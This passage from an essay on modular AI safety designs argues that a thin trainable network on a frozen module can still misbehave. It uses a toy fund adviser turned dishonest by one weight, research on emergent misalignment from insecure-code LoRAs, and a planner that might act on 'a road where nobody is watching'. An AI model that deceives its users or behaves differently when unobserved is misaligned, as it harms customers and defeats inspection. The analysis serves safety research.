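Suppose a frozen module reads descriptions of investment funds and estimates two numbers for each fund, the benefit to the customer (u) and the commission for the seller (p). Making good estimates may take billions of weights. The top network recommends the fund with the highest score:

score = u + w · p

It has a single weight, w. Suppose fund A has u = 3 and p = 0, and fund B has u = 1 and p = 2.

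| w | Score of fund A | Score of fund B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | B |

Changing one number makes an honest adviser dishonest about every fund the module can assess. The top network didn't have to learn anything about funds, because the module already provided the estimate it needed.

Choosing among behaviours that a network can already produce also takes little information. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024, however many weights produced them. The number of weights in the top network limits what that network can build on its own, but hardly limits which of the module's abilities it uses or what it uses them for.

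In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, to get a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 8 billion weights to score 91 per cent on a standard test of school mathematics. The necessary skills can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had them. An update this small worked only with reinforcement learning. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, probably because the model also tries to copy the many details in the examples.

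A smaller trainable part may even be worse in some cases. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 language model with 32 billion weights on insecure computer code, using LoRAs of increasing rank.

As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the model wrote more insecure code, as its training encouraged, but its general misbehaviour fell almost to zero. The paper's proposed explanation is that a larger adapter has room to learn the narrow skill precisely, while a tiny one has to use a broad tendency the model already has. The effect appeared only in the 32-billion-weight model and not in smaller ones, so it may not be a general rule. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a thin top network is safe just because it is thin.

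Tiplady's argument works better for narrow components than for whole language models. A visual module provides edges, objects and distances. A small top network can misuse these, for example by steering towards pedestrians, but the module contains no learned deceptive behaviour for it to draw on. A language model trained on the web has learned to imitate liars, salespeople and criminals, among others, and a small top network could draw on that. So when the frozen part is a complete language model, as in the hard-wired chips companies have designed so far, the number of remaining weights is a poor measure of safety.

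### Do inspected parts make an inspected whole?

Roman Leventov, who has written about modular AI designs, expects advanced systems to combine a few types of neural network with ordinary algorithms and tools such as simulators and theorem provers. But he argues that aligning and interpreting each component isn't enough to show that the whole system is aligned and interpretable. He made this objection to two other modular proposals, Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model and the company Conjecture's CoEms, and it applies equally to Tiplady's.

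Suppose two modules form a feedback loop, with A's output going into B and B's output going back into A. If A multiplies any error in its input by 1.5 and B multiplies any error by 0.8, each trip around the loop multiplies the error by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten trips it is about six times as large. If B multiplied errors by 0.6 instead, each trip would multiply them by 0.9 and they would shrink toward zero. An inspector who looked at only one of the modules couldn't tell whether errors would grow or shrink.

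In this example, someone who knows both multipliers and how the modules connect can work out the result in one line. Without this information, they would have to run the whole system, and the test might end before the problem appears. Inspecting the components doesn't replace studying the system, but it can make that much easier. Real modules, however, rarely reduce to a single multiplier.

Tiplady accepted that someone would still have to show that the top network was safe. His best reply to Leventov concerns ontology identification, working out how a system's internal representations correspond to things in the world. Without this, an inspector who finds that a planner responds strongly to activation 212 learns almost nothing. But if the planner gets its input from a standard visual component, and earlier research has shown that activation 212 represents the distance to the nearest pedestrian,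 the inspector learns that the planner responds strongly to that distance.

An inspector could then experiment at the interface by changing the distance from 30 metres to 5, with everything else held constant, and checking whether the car brakes. The inspector could repeat this at different speeds and in different weather. This tests the planner directly, so the inspector doesn't have to find or stage a photograph for every case, and the same test would work for every planner that uses the component.

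The method works only if the activation means the same thing in every situation and the planner gets its information about pedestrians only from there. If the interface has 4,096 numbers, the planner might also get that information from a combination of 50 others that nobody has labelled, and changing activation 212 would then be a misleading test of how it drives. A narrower interface makes this less likely, but it also removes detail that the system may need.

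Even perfect labels on the interface describe only the planner's inputs. A planner that remembers earlier events or forms its own concepts, such as "a road where nobody is watching", can act on something that no visual component represents. Inspectors would have to look for such concepts inside the planner, using the same methods as for any other network.
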